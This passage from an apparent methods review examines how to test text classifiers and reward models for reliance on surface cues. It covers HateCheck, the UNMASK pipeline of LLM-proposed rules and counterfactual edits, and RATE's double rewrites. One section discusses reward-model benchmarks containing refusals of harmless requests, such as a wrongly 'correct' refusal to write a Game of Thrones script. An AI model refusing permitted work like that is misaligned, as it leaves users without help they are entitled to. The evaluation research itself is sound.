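Each text with the phrase needs a matching text without it, and people should check the labels. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) used a similar crossed design to study human readers. Its 513 participants read posts with or without electronic nonverbal cues (written substitutes for tone and gesture). Half of the posts were literal and half were sarcastic. A language model proposed the sarcasm labels, and two researchers reviewed every one.

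The closest precedent for classifiers is *HateCheck* (2020), a set of 3,728 short test texts for hate speech detection, some of which quote a hateful sentence to condemn it. The table shows the accuracy of two BERT models trained on different datasets and of two commercial systems, Google's Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Test texts | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
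|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statement about a group | 91.4% | 80.7% | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Hateful statement quoted and condemned | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |

The middle row is misleading on its own. SiftNinja does best there only because it rarely calls anything hateful. The first BERT model does even worse on harmless sentences that merely name a group, so the quoted insults may not have caused its errors on quotations. The comparison suggests that hateful wording caused the errors only for Perspective and, to a lesser extent, the second BERT model.

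The choice of examples also matters. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that experts had written to hateful statements. Perspective's score for identity attacks wrongly flagged 21% of these replies, compared with 84% of the quotations in *HateCheck*. The service may have improved between the two tests, but the texts also differ. The *HateCheck* quotations often repeat a complete hateful statement, while the replies shared an average of only 3.4 consecutive words with the statements they answered. That average also covers a set of replies about misinformation.

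Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap for word overlap in natural language inference. On pairs where the second sentence shares most of its words with the first but does not follow from it, BERT got 12.9% right in a purpose-built test set and 82.5% right in ordinary data. To classify the purpose-built pairs correctly, BERT must also handle passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in the training data. Similarly, an empathy classifier might fail on sarcastic condolences because it can't recognize sarcasm. If it also fails on the matching sarcastic text without the phrase, the phrase is not causing the failure.

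### How UNMASK tests a pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of this process in *UNMASK*, from searching for candidate cues to editing the text. For natural language inference, they started with 5,000 training pairs from MultiNLI.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a rule in Python that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the rule matches its description. This produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty rules and duplicates left 172.
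2. The software runs every rule on the data and tests whether it is associated with a label, with a correction for the number of tests. A pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on the 30% held back, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. Filters remove patterns that are too weak or nearly universal, and the ten best go forward.
3. The trained classifier is then screened on counter-examples, which contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. The classifier has to predict the usual label more often on these than on comparable texts without the pattern.
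4. GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule returns false and the correct label stays the same. Its instructions forbid swapping in a near-synonym. The rule itself confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended answer. Failed edits go back with feedback.
5. For each accepted edit j, the software computes

Δp_j = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

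where the label is the one the pattern usually accompanies. A pattern counts as confirmed if the average is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

If an empathy classifier gave a reply a probability of 0.90 with the condolence and 0.60 without it, the change in probability (Δp) would be −30 percentage points. Comparing two versions of the same reply matters because separate replies differ from one another far more than the two versions do.

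The screening in step 3 resembles the "phrase without empathy" row of the two-by-two test, but it uses existing texts. In the inference experiment, all ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, and only the edits revealed a difference between the models.

### Nine patterns on BERT, six on RoBERTa

The edits confirmed the same nine patterns on BERT in all three training runs, and the same six on RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns, and the changes it lists appear to be for BERT.

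| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
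| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The odds ratios don't reliably show how large the effect is. The nine confirmed patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap and five involve negative or absolute words.

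The evidence is too thin to show whether either model uses the last pattern, although Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither does. The average change was −7.4 points over 27 pairs. For negation, a similar change of −7.9 points over 421 pairs counted as confirmation. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −17 to +2 points, which includes effects larger than any confirmed one. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

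The paper's example edit for this pattern replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the software counts the negation as removed even though a reader would say it is still there. If many edits did this, the measured changes would be too small.

Edits that accidentally change the correct label would bias the result in the other direction. A reviewer checked 50 accepted inference edits and judged that 45 had kept the label. If the other 10% each lowered the probability by 80 points, the average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Several confirmed effects are about that size. This calculation is pessimistic because the five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

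RoBERTa is a useful check because it was given the same edited texts. Its output hardly changed for the fourth pattern in the table (t = −0.11), so BERT's drop is unlikely to be due to a change in the correct label. RoBERTa's results were less clear for the two other patterns confirmed only on BERT (t = −1.67 and −1.38). Testing the difference between the models directly would have been more informative than noting that BERT's result was significant and RoBERTa's was not.

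On a dataset of toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns on both models and changed the predicted probabilities much more. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 percentage points, and removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered it by 46.3.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the rules to build balanced training groups and retrained the models. BERT's accuracy on the purpose-built overlap test rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the toxic comments, its lowest accuracy across combinations of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers got with hand-labelled groups. The first gain is further evidence that BERT had relied on overlap, because weakening the link between overlap and the label should barely help a model that ignored overlap.

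### Why the sentiment edits found nothing

On the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, the statistical stage selected lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the ten patterns on SST-2 and eight of the ten on IMDB occurred often enough to test on BERT. The edits confirmed none of them, with average changes of −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

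Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because the task measures sentiment, whereas word overlap has no logical connection to whether one sentence follows from another. They take the result as a sign that the edits correctly rule out patterns that are not shortcuts.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two things that people call "spurious": a single word that carries information about the label, and a cue that has no causal connection with the label. "Excellent" fits the first description but not the second, so a good sentiment model should react to it. This distinction explains why it is acceptable for a model to use such words, but not why removing them has no effect.

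A likelier explanation is that the edit had to keep the review positive, so other words had to express the praise. For example, a crude classifier might count the words in a review that appear on a long list of positive words, then double the count to get its logit. It would give both "An excellent film" and "A film I loved" a logit of 2, so the edit would show no effect even though the classifier only counts words. An edit to "I went back to see it the next day" would lower the logit to 0 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. The test can therefore detect reliance on sentiment vocabulary in general only if the edits express the sentiment without that vocabulary. The ban on near-synonyms should help, but the human check covered inference and toxicity, not sentiment.

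Measuring the change in probability may also have hidden an effect. A drop from 0.999 to 0.990 is less than one percentage point, but it lowers the logit by 2.3. A long IMDB review also usually has plenty of other praise left after "excellent" is removed.

The toxicity result is also evidence against the original interpretation. Words like "idiot" are as relevant to the task as "excellent" is, yet removing them had the largest effect. Perhaps the remaining text is hostile in subtler ways that the classifier is worse at recognising.

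Similarly, if an editor replaces the condolence "I'm sorry to hear that" with "That's such awful news", a classifier that relies on stock phrases in general will show no change, because both are stock phrases. The rule should therefore cover the whole list of formulaic expressions. It would also help to test texts that keep the word but change the label, such as the negative review "An excellent cast, wasted on this script", which keeps "excellent".

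### Apologetic refusals in reward model data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies and are often used to train it. Outside one special category, each prompt has one correct reply and three incorrect ones. In the Safety part, apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5. The main text gives an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, but according to the appendix, that figure is for a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in reply to a request involving personal information.

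Both numbers describe the benchmark. No reward model was tested, so they don't show that any model prefers an apology. The correlation may also result from how the benchmark was built. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) builds each Safety item from one reply that does not comply with the request and three that do. If declining is correct and refusals usually apologise, apologetic words will predict the correct reply.

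Testing whether a classifier relies on the wording of refusals would need examples where refusing is wrong, which two older benchmarks include. *RM-Bench* (2024) has harmless prompts, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and marks refusals as incorrect. *RewardBench* (2024) has similar prompts, but where no model had produced a refusal, its developers inserted the stock phrase "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Labels can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a Safety item in RewardBench 2 whose "correct" reply refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script, although the request raises no safety concern.

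Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models with edited pairs of replies and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each of five features. The models they studied preferred replies formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. Editing the text shows how large an effect is, and human judgements of the same pairs help to show whether the effect is a fault.

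### What else the edit changes

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. In one example, a reward model scored a review full of typos at −7.6. After a rewrite meant to change only whether the review began with a vowel, the score rose to −5.6, entirely because the spelling had been corrected.

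Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a reply with the phrase, the editor first removes it and then puts it back, and

effect = score(phrase put back) − score(phrase removed)

The editor rewrote both texts, so both have clean spelling. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was 0, which is correct. Reber and colleagues then measured the effect of length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the effect should be close to zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate fell below zero, but the two-rewrite estimate barely changed.

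The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same whether the edit removes or restores the phrase, and that their effects add to the phrase's effect. An editor that replaces a condolence with other warm words, and deletes those words when it restores the condolence, would break the first assumption. Many condolences are complete sentences, which the developer can delete or insert exactly without a language model. Deleting a neutral sentence of the same length from the same replies would show how much of the change comes from shortening the text.

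The joint removal of patterns in *UNMASK* is harder to deal with, because the combined change can be smaller than the effect of a single pattern. If one cue raises the logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing. In a stricter test on the toxic comments, which removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT, all except interjections (p = 0.068).

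The method can also find only features that a program can check with a rule, such as the phrase "sorry to hear", a reply's length or the number of shared words. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that rules can't check for topic or style, so the method would miss a classifier's reaction to a generally canned tone. People could still write pairs of replies that differ in tone, but keeping the empathy constant would be hard.

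### What attribution still adds

Editing the text tests only cues that have already been identified as suspects. In *UNMASK*, a language model lists these cues from the training examples, without any information about the classifier. It could easily miss words like "somehow" and "anyway", which were identified from SLALOM scores and then helped to flip the label of a positive review. Attribution scores are computed from the classifier itself, so they can point to cues that look unremarkable in the data.

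Attribution also covers more text than editing, because computing gradients for every reply in a large collection takes little compute, whereas each edit must be checked to make sure the label still applies. Suppose edits confirm that the classifier relies on "I'm sorry to hear that". The developer can then look for replies labelled empathic that contain none of the listed phrases but have high attribution scores on other words. These replies may contain variants the rule missed, such as "so sorry about this", which the developer can add to the list and test by editing them out.
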